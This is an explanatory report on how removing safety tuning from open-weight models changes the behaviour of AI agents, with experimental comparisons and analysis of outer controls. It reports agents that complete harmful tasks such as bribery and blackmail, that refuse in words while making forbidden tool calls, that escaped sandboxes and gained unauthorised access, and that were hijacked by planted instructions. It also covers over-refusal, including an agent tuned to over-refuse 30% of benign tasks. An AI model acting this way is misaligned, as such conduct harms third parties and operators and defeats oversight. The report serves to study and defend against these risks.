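# Uncensored open-weight models in AI agents: what removing safety tuning changes

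## Open weights, safety tuning and agents

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. Before release, most large developers train their models to refuse requests the developers judge harmful. Anyone who has the parameters can undo that training, and people commonly call the result an uncensored model. For some years, the worry was about what such models might write. The same models now also run agents, which can send email, execute code and spend money on somebody's behalf. Understanding what the missing refusals change in agents requires a few concepts that specialists often use loosely.

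### What changes when the weights are public

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release such models, describes weights as parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training adjusts the weights, which then hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without further help from the developer.

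Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most leading models called "open source" come without their training data and training process. An outsider can run and alter such an open-weight model but could not rebuild it from scratch, so it is not quite open source.

With a closed model, the user sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, so the developer can watch for abuse, suspend an account or replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download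 more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. If OpenAI took down the page, existing copies would still work and their owners could still share them.

Patching is limited in the same way. A developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that it helps only where downstream users choose to install it. The developer also cannot see how people use copies on private machines. Closed models usually run with guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A developer can release a guard model with its open weights, but Casper and colleagues call it trivial for the user to disable. The safety training in the weights is therefore the only safeguard that reliably comes with each copy, at least until someone modifies the weights.

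Open release can still be the right choice. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the actual model, small firms and poorer countries can build on it, and a hospital or law office can keep its records on its own premises. Keeping data on site matters a good deal for an agent that reads private mail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement, weighs such benefits against the risk of misuse. It warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their weights stayed closed. It also estimates that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

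### What safety tuning trains

During pretraining, a language model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage. Safety tuning comes later and uses far less data. The developer pairs requests it considers harmful or delicate with the responses it wants, then trains the model to respond in similar ways. The simplest of these responses is a refusal, in which the model declines to do what the user asked.

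*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the usual safety-training response into two parts, the statement of refusal and the rationale for it. The researchers trained models on one part, the other, or both, using safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples. At every dataset size, the models trained only on rationales refused fewer legitimate requests than the others did. Refusing a legitimate request, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, is called over-refusal and is a persistent drawback of safety tuning.

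OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, is an old example, but it shows that a developer can make an agent refuse more harmful tasks and fewer harmless ones at the same time. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and acknowledged in the *Operator System Card* (2025) that it had tuned the agent to be especially cautious and that the agent over-refused substantially more than GPT-4o. Four months later OpenAI moved the product to a newer model and trained it on the same examples of harmful agent tasks. In OpenAI's tests, the newer version refused slightly more of the harmful tasks, while its over-refusal rate fell from 30% to 13%.

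Refusing is also not the same as being safe, which makes almost every experiment in this field harder to interpret. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) checked the same answers with two automatic judges, one for harmful content and one for compliance. Compliance was generally more common than harmful content, so the models often went along with a dubious request but produced something harmless. A drop in refusals therefore doesn't mean an equal rise in harmful answers.

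Safety tuning mostly changes which requests a model refuses, and has much less effect on the knowledge it contains. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, so a model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may well contain the explanation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tested this on two open-weight families, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, by measuring dangerous capabilities before and after safeguards were removed. The difference, which the paper calls the safety gap, grew with model size. A developer that tests only the version with safeguards intact will therefore underestimate the dangerous capabilities of the model it is releasing.

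Some ways of removing safeguards also degrade a model's answers, so an uncensored derivative can be slightly worse than its parent. A small model that could not plan a break-in with its refusals in place will still be unable to after they are removed.

### Two origins of uncensored models

Some uncensored models never learned to refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of their use in cybercrime, describes developers who remove refusals and moral commentary from the training data so that the model learns to answer any request. The study distinguishes this from training on deliberately toxic material, which aims to make a model better at producing harmful content. Training on toxic material is more worrying because it can add harmful capabilities as well as remove refusals.

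Other uncensored models began as stock models, which are open-weight models as their developers released them, with safety tuning. Someone then altered the finished model to refuse little or nothing, producing an uncensored derivative. If they edited the weights directly, without retraining, the copy is usually labelled "abliterated". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, defines "uncensoring" as the intentional removal of refusal behaviour from the weights themselves, which excludes switching off an external filter.

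Removing safety tuning has become cheap and needs little expertise, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the American broadcaster NPR published by WXXI News. However, Tse and colleagues note in their framework that the largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, so the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They also warn that ordinary retraining on harmless data, such as a company's product catalogue, can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A model's name therefore may not show that it refuses less than the model it was built from.

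The effect of missing refusals is easier to isolate in a derivative than in a model that never learned to refuse. A researcher can give a derivative and the stock model it came from the same task in the same software, and attribute a difference in behaviour to the alteration. A model that never learned to refuse often has no such counterpart. If it behaves badly as an agent, the cause may be the missing refusals, the rest of its training data, or that it is an older and weaker model.

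People want these models for many reasons. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity research, police simulations of terrorist attacks, pornography and a would-be phone scammer on a crime forum. A developer of software that removes safety tuning told NPR that he objects to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable. Whether or not he is right, over-refusal gives honest users a reason to want these models.

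### How an agent works

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, receiving their results and continuing. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes a popular short definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and contrasts agents with workflows in which a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into planning, acting and observing, and do not count a system without this loop as an agent.

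The model takes in text (sometimes images) and produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. This software is called the harness, or agent framework. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no agreed definition of "harness". Some authors, including Reid and colleagues, use "scaffold" for the tools and memory and "harness" for the part that runs the loop. Increasingly, though, "harness" means the whole layer around the model, which supplies the tools, runs the actions and keeps the history.

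Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to book a room for Thursday's budget meeting. The harness sends the model a text containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools (search the inbox, check the room calendar, reserve a room, send a message) and the worker's request. The model outputs a call to the search tool, so the harness searches the inbox and adds the messages it finds to the text. They show that the meeting is at two o'clock for seven people and that a colleague uses a wheelchair. On the next pass, the model calls the room calendar, which lists two free rooms, one of them up a flight of stairs. The model then calls the reservation tool to book the other. The harness may pause for the worker's approval before making the reservation. The model then drafts a note to the seven attendees, the harness sends it, and the loop ends.

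In this example, the model only produces requests. The harness carries them out on the mailbox and calendar, within the permissions the worker has granted. Such restrictions are outer controls, a term that also covers sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), network limits, human approval and monitoring. Editing a model's weights doesn't change these controls, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can generally choose the harness too, including a permissive one.

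The other feature is that the model receives the worker's request, the standing instructions and an email from a stranger as one long text. Nothing in the words themselves guarantees that the model will treat the email as information and the request as an order.

Competence at this kind of work comes largely from the model. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to developers who train models specifically to build multi-step plans and use tools. An uncensored derivative starts with that training in its weights, but experimenters have to measure how much of it survives the alteration.

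### Three risks under one phrase

In computer security, an attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can get at a system. When applied to AI agents, the phrase is used for different kinds of risk. When Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models have a larger attack surface than closed ones, they are referring to people who tamper with a model and use it for harm. The American standards agency NIST asked industry about a different set of risks in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers attacks on agents, hidden backdoors and the misbehaviour of models that nobody has compromised. It expressly excludes the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Both uses of the phrase are reasonable, but a finding about one kind of risk does not necessarily apply to the other. Claims that uncensored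 models "increase the attack surface" of agents tend to assume that it does.

OpenAI more usefully divided the risks of its browser agent by whether they come from the user, a website or the model.

Misuse occurs when the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, uses it to harm others. The room-booking assistant, for example, could send false invoices to everyone in the address book. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that control phones, defines misuse as a user intentionally requesting something that would break regulations or harm other people if it succeeded. Its less severe examples include fake reviews and coordinated false reports. Refusals address this risk more directly than any other, while the operator's own outer controls help least, because the operator is the adversary and can remove them. The relevant measure is how much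 more harm an operator can do with an uncensored model than with the stock version. Neither model's level of harm is obvious, since stock models comply with some harmful requests and a fully compliant agent may still lack the skill to complete them.

In a hijacking, the operator is the victim. An outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file, and the agent acts on them. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. For example, a message in the inbox might tell the assistant to forward the worker's correspondence to an unknown address. Nothing said so far shows that an agent follows planted instructions more often when its model has lost its refusals, though many people assume it does. Forwarding mail is an ordinary task, and the instruction is wrong because of where it came from, so a model trained to decline harmful requests may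 still comply. If the planted instruction is flagrantly criminal, a stock model has a second reason to refuse, and removing refusals might well make a difference. Only experiments that compare the stock and uncensored versions under the same attack can settle how often this happens.

Finally, an agent can do damage that nobody asked for. When OpenAI tested its agent on everyday tasks without safeguards, the agent sent an email to the wrong recipient and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Another example, from NIST, is specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of its goal in a way its designers did not intend. These cases involve no harmful request for the model to refuse, so it is hard to say in advance whether safety tuning helps. It might instil some general caution about deleting files or spending money, and removing the tuning might remove that caution too. Or it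 might only make the agent balk at legitimate work. The question is whether an agent does more unrequested damage on permitted tasks with an uncensored model than with the original, and whether it completes more of those tasks.

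## What a refusal stops in an agent, and what other controls stop

A refusal is one of several things that can keep an agent from doing harm. The effect of removing refusals depends on how often the model would have refused, whether the agent could have completed the harmful task, and whether something else would have stopped it.

### One harmful request, step by step

Suppose a clerk asks a firm's AI office assistant to send false invoices to everyone in the address book, payable to the clerk's own bank account. The firm, which is the assistant's operator, is honest.

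The harness might first pass the request to a guard model, which may catch a request for "false invoices" but miss the same job described as a billing update. Guard models have similar trouble with actions. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a way to check agents' tool calls, gives the example of a command that erases a whole disk. The verdict of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, will depend on the text around the command, even though what matters is that the command can't be undone.

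If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, and it has more than one chance to do so because the harness calls it again after every action. It might agree to update some billing details, read the address book, and refuse only when the next step is to send an email containing a stranger's account number. But a refusal stops the action only if the model also doesn't make the tool call. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes agents that wrote something like a refusal and made the forbidden call anyway.

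Tool permissions are the next control. If the firm lets the assistant write drafts but not send them, the fraud stops there, and no software has to judge the clerk's intentions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends setting such fixed rules outside the model wherever possible, because they still work when an attacker has confused the model. Its other examples include read-only defaults and transaction limits.

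The harness may also hold the messages until a manager approves them. A manager who opens one invoice will probably notice the account number, but one who has to approve three hundred messages a day may not. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists this decline in the quality of review as the main limitation of human approval. Approval gives no protection if the harness requests it from the clerk instead.

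A sandbox would do little here, since sending mail is part of the assistant's job. Sandboxes matter more when an agent runs code. Their designers assume, as *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts it, that someone will eventually compromise the agent, and they try to limit the damage. Network limits could stop the assistant from uploading the address book to an outside website, but they have to allow access to the mail server.

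Finally, if the firm rents its model, the provider also monitors how it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider monitoring far easier than building safety into a model. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries from the same account, and sometimes at an attack that has already happened, though some customers may have paid by then.

### Which controls survive

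The clerk could instead run an uncensored model on a private computer at home, which would make the clerk the operator. The table compares this case with an honest firm that hosts the same uncensored model itself.

| Control | Honest operator | Malicious operator |
|---|---|---|
| Model's refusal | Gone | Gone |
| Model provider's monitoring | Gone, though the operator can keep its own logs | Gone |
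| Guard model | Remains if the operator installs one | Gone |
| Tool permissions | Remain if the operator sets them | Gone |
| Human approval | Remains if the operator wants it | Worthless, since the operator approves everything |
| Sandbox and network limits | Remain if the operator sets them | Gone, or there only to protect the operator |
| Defences of other parties, such as mail filters and banks' fraud checks | Remain | Remain |

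A firm that hosts its own model loses the provider's monitoring, whether the model is stock or uncensored. Switching from a stock model to an uncensored one removes only the refusals.

Some limits can be under the operator's control or someone else's. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that buy and sell, recommends enforcing spending limits where software signs payments or holds credentials, separately from the model. A dishonest operator who runs that software can raise the limit, but a card issuer's limit applies regardless of what the operator wants.

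### A rough formula

A simple model helps to show how these pieces combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

chance of harm = (1 − r) × k × (1 − s)

Here r is the chance that the model refuses a harmful request, k is the chance that the agent can do the task if it tries, and s is the chance that the outer controls stop it.

In this example, a stock model refuses nine in ten harmful requests (r = 0.9), the agent can do half the tasks (k = 0.5), and other controls stop four in five harmful attempts (s = 0.8). The chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. With an uncensored model that never refuses (r = 0), the chance rises to 10%. If removing the refusals also damages the model, so that k falls to 0.1, the chance is 2%.

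A malicious operator switches off the outer controls, so s is 0. The chance of harm is then 5% with the stock model and 50% with the uncensored one. Mail filters and banks may still prevent some of that harm, but the formula doesn't include them.

With k and s fixed, removing refusals multiplies the chance of harm by 1/(1 − r), which is ten in both cases. The absolute increase is r × k × (1 − s), or 9 percentage points for the honest operator and 45 for the malicious one. Removal therefore adds the most risk when the stock model refused often (high r), the agent is competent (high k) and other controls are unlikely to stop the harm (low s).

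If the stock model had refused only two requests in ten, switching to the uncensored model would raise the malicious operator's success rate from 40% to 50%, which is hardly worth the trouble of finding another model. The benefit of switching therefore depends heavily on the refusal rates that experimenters measure in agents. Damage to k matters too, but it has to be severe to cancel out the lost refusals. In the example, k would have to fall below 0.05, a tenth of its original value, before the uncensored agent became less dangerous than the stock one.

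The formula also covers only one attempt, and a malicious operator can try again. If each attempt with the stock model had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. Real attempts at the same task are not independent, since an agent that lacks a skill will probably lack it next time too. But when a refusal depends on how the request is worded, an operator who keeps rewording the request is more likely to succeed than the single-attempt figure suggests.

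### Why the factors are not independent

The formula treats r, k and s as separate quantities. In practice they affect one another, sometimes enough to make the product misleading.

An average refusal rate is of limited use without knowing which tasks the model refused. Suppose an agent could complete half of a set of harmful tasks, and its model refuses half of the set. With no outer controls, the formula gives a 25% chance of harm. The true chance is zero if the model refuses exactly the tasks the agent could have completed, and 50% if it refuses exactly the tasks the agent would have failed. Removing the refusals raises the chance of harm to 50% in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second.

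Removing refusals can also make an agent better or worse at its tasks. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared stock models with uncensored derivatives on authorised security work. Two derivatives of Google's Gemma 4 models did better than the originals, even on ordinary coding. An abliterated Llama 3.1 did worse than the original, mostly because it kept getting tool calls wrong.

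A more capable agent is also more likely to find gaps in the controls around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, discusses an incident in which OpenAI ran agents in internal training and tests with some model-level safeguards off. Agents in separate sandboxes used a shared software package service to exchange messages and get around the network limits. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

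The paper attributes the problem to the way OpenAI built the controls. The package service would make internet requests on an agent's behalf, and agents that were supposed to be isolated could all write to it. This diagnosis is fair, but an operator can't be sure of finding every such flaw beforehand. In the formula, s tends to fall as k rises.

Refusals and outer controls can also fail together. A guard model and a refusal both rely heavily on wording, so a harmless-sounding request may get past both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail in one case in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. A refusal pairs better with a ban on sending mail than with a guard model,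 because the refusal and the ban fail for quite different reasons.

The operator's choices link r and s more directly. Someone who chose an uncensored model because the stock one kept refusing requests may well find approval prompts annoying too and switch them off, removing both safeguards without any bad intent.

### Judging a request by its wording

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the text of a phishing email can be the same as that of an ordinary email. It might mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails. The dishonest clerk could similarly ask the model for a polite note about new bank details, which honest firms also send.

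Requests for authorised work often sound harmful even when the work is legitimate. David and Gervais had agents find and confirm defects that the researchers had planted in small pieces of code, inside a sandbox. A description of this work can look much like a description of an attack. David and Gervais call refusal "context-poor" when the model judges from the prompt alone, because the permission and the containment are in the surrounding system. Refusing in such a case protects nobody and leaves a defect unconfirmed. A user can tell the model that the work is authorised, but someone without permission can make the same claim.

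This argument explains how refusals could spoil permitted work, but it does not establish how often they do. In David and Gervais's tests, the larger Gemma model did poorly even though it never refused.

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) say that an action overreaches when it uses authority the user did not grant. A command to delete user 7731 has no harmful words in it, and it may be routine maintenance or a disaster depending on who wanted it and what they were entitled to do. Since neither fact is in the command, Li and Zhao conclude that no amount of training can install this kind of safety. They propose that a separate program hold the list of permissions, check each action against it, and then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person.

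Their example is a model trained to resist planted instructions. It carried out an unauthorised account deletion in 78% of attacks of that kind, whereas the model without this extra training refused. The result is a good reason to distrust that particular training. It also somewhat weakens their conclusion, because the original model refused correctly with only text to go on.

An operator can write the limits of an agent's authority into its prompt, as Yu and colleagues did in a simulated bank. Their rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get round the cap. They tested two fairly old open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral had no violations on plain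 requests but had them in 76% of the internal-adjustment requests. The models often broke rules that were in their prompts, which is a better argument for enforcing rules outside the model than the claim that the model lacks the relevant information.

Enforcement can also fail. When researchers asked a model without tools for a $2,000 transfer, it declined, but the same model with tools made two transfers of $1,000. A control that checked only the size of each transfer would allow both.

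Yu and colleagues also ran a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers, to count attempts. Counting attempts is useful when comparing a stock model with an uncensored one, because if the outer controls stopped everything, neither model would cause harm, even if one attempted ten times as many harmful actions.

### In the model or around it

NIST's request for information lists model-level controls, system-level controls and human oversight without ranking them. Much of the recent research puts the controls around the model first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program. People can read an explicit rule, check it against a specification and tighten it without allowing anything it already forbade, but a change to a model's training offers no such assurance.

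In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 publicly reported incidents involving language models and agents. They judged that working outer controls could have fully prevented 40 and partly mitigated 11, leaving one that was mainly about the model's own goals. They advocate outer controls, and they made these judgements in hindsight, when it is easier to see which control was missing. The list also leaves out the harmful requests that models refused, because successful refusals are rarely reported. The review supports building better controls, but it doesn't show how much refusals were contributing.

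Outer controls also need someone to write down what the agent may do. A spending cap is easy to write, but "do not share sensitive data" is hard because no program can enforce it until someone defines "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such instructions into exact rules as an unsolved problem. In one of its cases, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many network commands but exempted one that looked harmless. A planted instruction could make the agent leak passwords and keys through that command.

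There is a reasonable case for keeping some control in the model. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Li and Zhao also accept refusals as a remedy for harmful text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* includes a safety-trained model in its minimum set of defences, along with sandboxing, logging and human review of irreversible actions, so an operator who installs an uncensored model starts below that minimum.

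Much of the disagreement arises because people have different operators in mind. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes that an authorised user, administrator or developer sets the rules, and Ng and colleagues expressly leave malicious deployments out of scope. Their advice therefore suits a firm worried about hijacking or accidents, which can make up for at least some of the lost refusals with tighter permissions, but it does nothing to stop operators who intend harm.

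Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort against such people into defences on the target's side, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They acknowledge that this places a great burden on the rest of society.

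## Experiments on harmful tasks

An uncensored model helps a malicious operator more when the stock model refuses more often. Most tests measure refusal in chat, where the model can only write, and their results have poorly predicted what the same model does with tools.

### Llama 3.1 before and after

In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) made an early direct comparison. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 models 28 harmful tasks and access to a simulated mailbox, a simulated cryptocurrency wallet, a folder of private files and real web search. In one task, the agent had to bribe a senator to vote against a bill. It emailed an offer, received a scripted reply asking for the money first, and sent the cryptocurrency. Other tasks included blackmail, stealing a password from the files and persuading someone not to vote.

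The stock 70-billion-parameter (70B) model refused all 28 requests in chat, but with tools it completed 18 and refused 7. The researchers then removed the model's refusal behavior and ran the tasks again. They did the same with the smaller 8B model and tested all four versions on 24 permitted tasks.

| Model | Harmful tasks completed (of 28) | Refused | Failed otherwise | Permitted tasks completed (of 24) |
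|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, stock | 18 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, uncensored | 26 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stock | 18 | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 26 | 0 | 2 | 19 |

The stock Llama agent completed most of the 28 harmful tasks, although the chat results alone would have led a reader to expect it to refuse them all. Removing the refusals let the agent complete eight more. Lermen and colleagues concluded that Llama's safety training had not carried over well to agents.

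The 8B results are harder to interpret. The text and the full table both give 18 completed tasks, and the table lists 3 refusals, but according to a chart caption, the model refused most of the harmful tasks. The low figure is probably right, since a 2026 experiment described below found a similar refusal rate for the same model. It is unclear why removing three refusals led to eight more completed tasks. The researchers looked only at each agent's final output, so some of the seven other failures may have begun with a refusal earlier in the run. Some of the gain may also be due to chance.

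With only 28 tasks, chance can affect the results considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the stock models' completion rate runs from about 46% to 79%, and even that range assumes the tasks are independent, although several are near-duplicates. For example, two involve blackmail for cryptocurrency, and two involve persuading someone to rent a computing cluster. Every model, stock or altered, also had standing instructions that no rules applied to it. This may have made the stock agents more compliant, although the same instructions had no such effect in chat.

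### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of tools more cleanly in their simulated bank, because they kept the prompts and rules the same whether or not the model could make transfers. Besides the plain and "internal adjustment" requests described earlier, they tried requests that needed some arithmetic first. With tools, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 82% of these, and Mistral in 57%. When the request described an emergency, the figures were 12% and 18%. Llama's figure for plain requests was 63%, so a request's wording also matters a great deal.

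The experiment by Yu and colleagues is still an imperfect test of refusal. A model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer, so they had to compare bad advice from models without tools to bad actions from models with them. They write in their abstract that, without tools, both models always followed the rules, but Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of the arithmetic requests and 18% of the emergencies. The requests were routine transfers that exceeded a limit, and safety training is much more likely to cover blackmail than a bank's transfer cap. The study also included no uncensored model.

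In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five stock open-weight models on plainly improper requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, such as quietly pulling a patient's full record without an access request. They wrote matching versions of the requests with and without tools. Among the requests each model refused in chat, the share that led to a forbidden tool call in the version with tools was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Qwen and Llama had refused almost the same share of requests in chat, about three quarters.

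Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also tended not to use tools on harmless requests, so much of its apparent safety came from using tools less in general.

Explicit safety reminders in the standing instructions helped some models more than others. They cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen still made forbidden calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat. A malicious operator can also leave the reminders out or tell the agent to use its tools freely, an instruction that nearly doubled Mistral's rate.

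A model can also refuse and act in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, and found that all six sometimes declined a request in their final message after already trying to carry it out. Even when the models had standing instructions to check that an action was authorised, this still happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 attempts. Scoring only the final messages would have counted those runs as safe.

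Cartagena and Teixeira also switched on a separate program that blocked forbidden calls. It reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models tried to make forbidden calls about as often as before.

### How current stock models behave

AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2025, pairs harmful requests with simulated tools that could carry them out. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark's two measures. A judge model grades each run from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria for the task, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task poorly gets a low score. A separate check records whether the agent refused at any point.

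Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used AgentHarm's requests to measure refusals in eight stock open-weight models. They gave each model the requests first in ordinary chat, then with the relevant tools visible but an instruction to answer in prose, and finally with an instruction to act.

| Stock model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to act |
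|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B are indistinguishable in chat, but when told to act, Llama refused 10% of the requests and Gemma refused 78%. Llama's rate is close to the 3 refusals in 28 in Lermen et al.'s table, but far below the majority stated in its caption.

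The results also suggest that the lesson from Llama 3.1 doesn't apply equally to all models. Google's Gemma 4 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept most of their refusals when they had tools, so removing those refusals could change their behavior a lot. By the illustrative formula, an uncensored gpt-oss-20b that never refused would attempt nearly five times as many of these requests as the stock model, while an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B would attempt only about 10% more than its stock version.

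Rodríguez and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. With tools present, they could still use this activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it. The difference was largest for the third of requests that registered as least harmful, where the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. If this holds more widely, an agent built on an unmodified model will still refuse some flagrant crimes but carry out much of the petty fraud it would refuse to discuss in chat.

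The remaining refusals were also easier to break when models had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues ran an automated attack on requests that a model had refused both in chat and with tools. For Llama 3.1 70B, the attack succeeded every time with tools and never in chat. For Gemma 4, it succeeded on only 20% to 25% of the requests with tools. A determined operator may therefore have little need for an uncensored version of Llama 3.1, but more need for one of Gemma 4.

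These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. The team used a judge model to detect refusals in chat but checked for particular tool calls when it told the models to act, so some of the gap may come from the difference in scoring. Where possible, it also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering.

Reasoning appears to make agents much less likely to take harmful actions. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks they could finish only by taking a harmful action. Without reasoning, the open-weight models and a group of flagship models that the researchers accessed over the internet took that action on 71% to 92% of tasks. With reasoning, the range was 18% to 52%. The same models completed at least 92% of closely matched harmless tasks, so they weren't just refusing everything or failing to work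 the computer.

Five proprietary models took the harmful action on at most 3.6% of tasks, but three of them completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions. At its high-effort setting, GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action on 0.2% of tasks, more because it usually ran out of steps before finishing anything than because it refused.

The harness can also change the result, even when the model stays the same. In *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 rejected 54% of requests on its own, 26% inside one research agent and 12% inside another. In *AgentHazard* (2026), which tests computer-use agents with a range of attacks, Kimi K2 behaved harmfully at rates from 17% to 96%, depending on the test conditions. A model's refusal rate on its own is therefore of limited use for predicting how removing its refusals would affect an agent.

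### Newer comparisons of stock and uncensored models

Barbero Castejon and Vecina Tebar (2025) compared five stock models with uncensored derivatives in *Actions speak louder than words*, a report for a three-day hackathon organised by Apart Research in November 2025. Their 125 scenarios covered cybersecurity, bioengineering and decisions that could lead to physical or social harm. Each scenario gave the agent a malicious instruction and simulated tools, and the researchers recorded whether the agent called at least one potentially harmful tool.

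The stock version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called a harmful tool in 1% of the decision-making scenarios, none of the bioengineering ones and 55% of the cybersecurity ones. The uncensored version did so in 94%, 68% and 87%, respectively. Averaged over the three areas, the rate rose from 19% to 83%.

MiroThinker 8B, a research model, also started from a low rate, but its increase was statistically significant only in bioengineering, where the rate rose from 12% to 44%. The other three pairs (Qwen3 in two sizes and Ministral 8B) showed no significant change. In cybersecurity and bioengineering, the stock models in those pairs already called harmful tools in 84% or more of the scenarios, leaving little room for an increase.

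These results are rough, but they fit well with the AgentHarm figures, in which the smaller gpt-oss model refused more often with tools than any other. An agent counted as successful if it called a harmful tool once, even if the call accomplished nothing. The team left tests on neutral tasks for future work, so it couldn't tell whether a derivative had also lost some of its skill. The bioengineering percentages also don't match the 35 scenarios given in the report, since 12% and 44% of 35 are not whole numbers. They would fit 25 scenarios, or perhaps an average over repeated runs. These problems probably don't explain a rise from 1% to 94%, but they are a good reason not to rely on the smaller differences.

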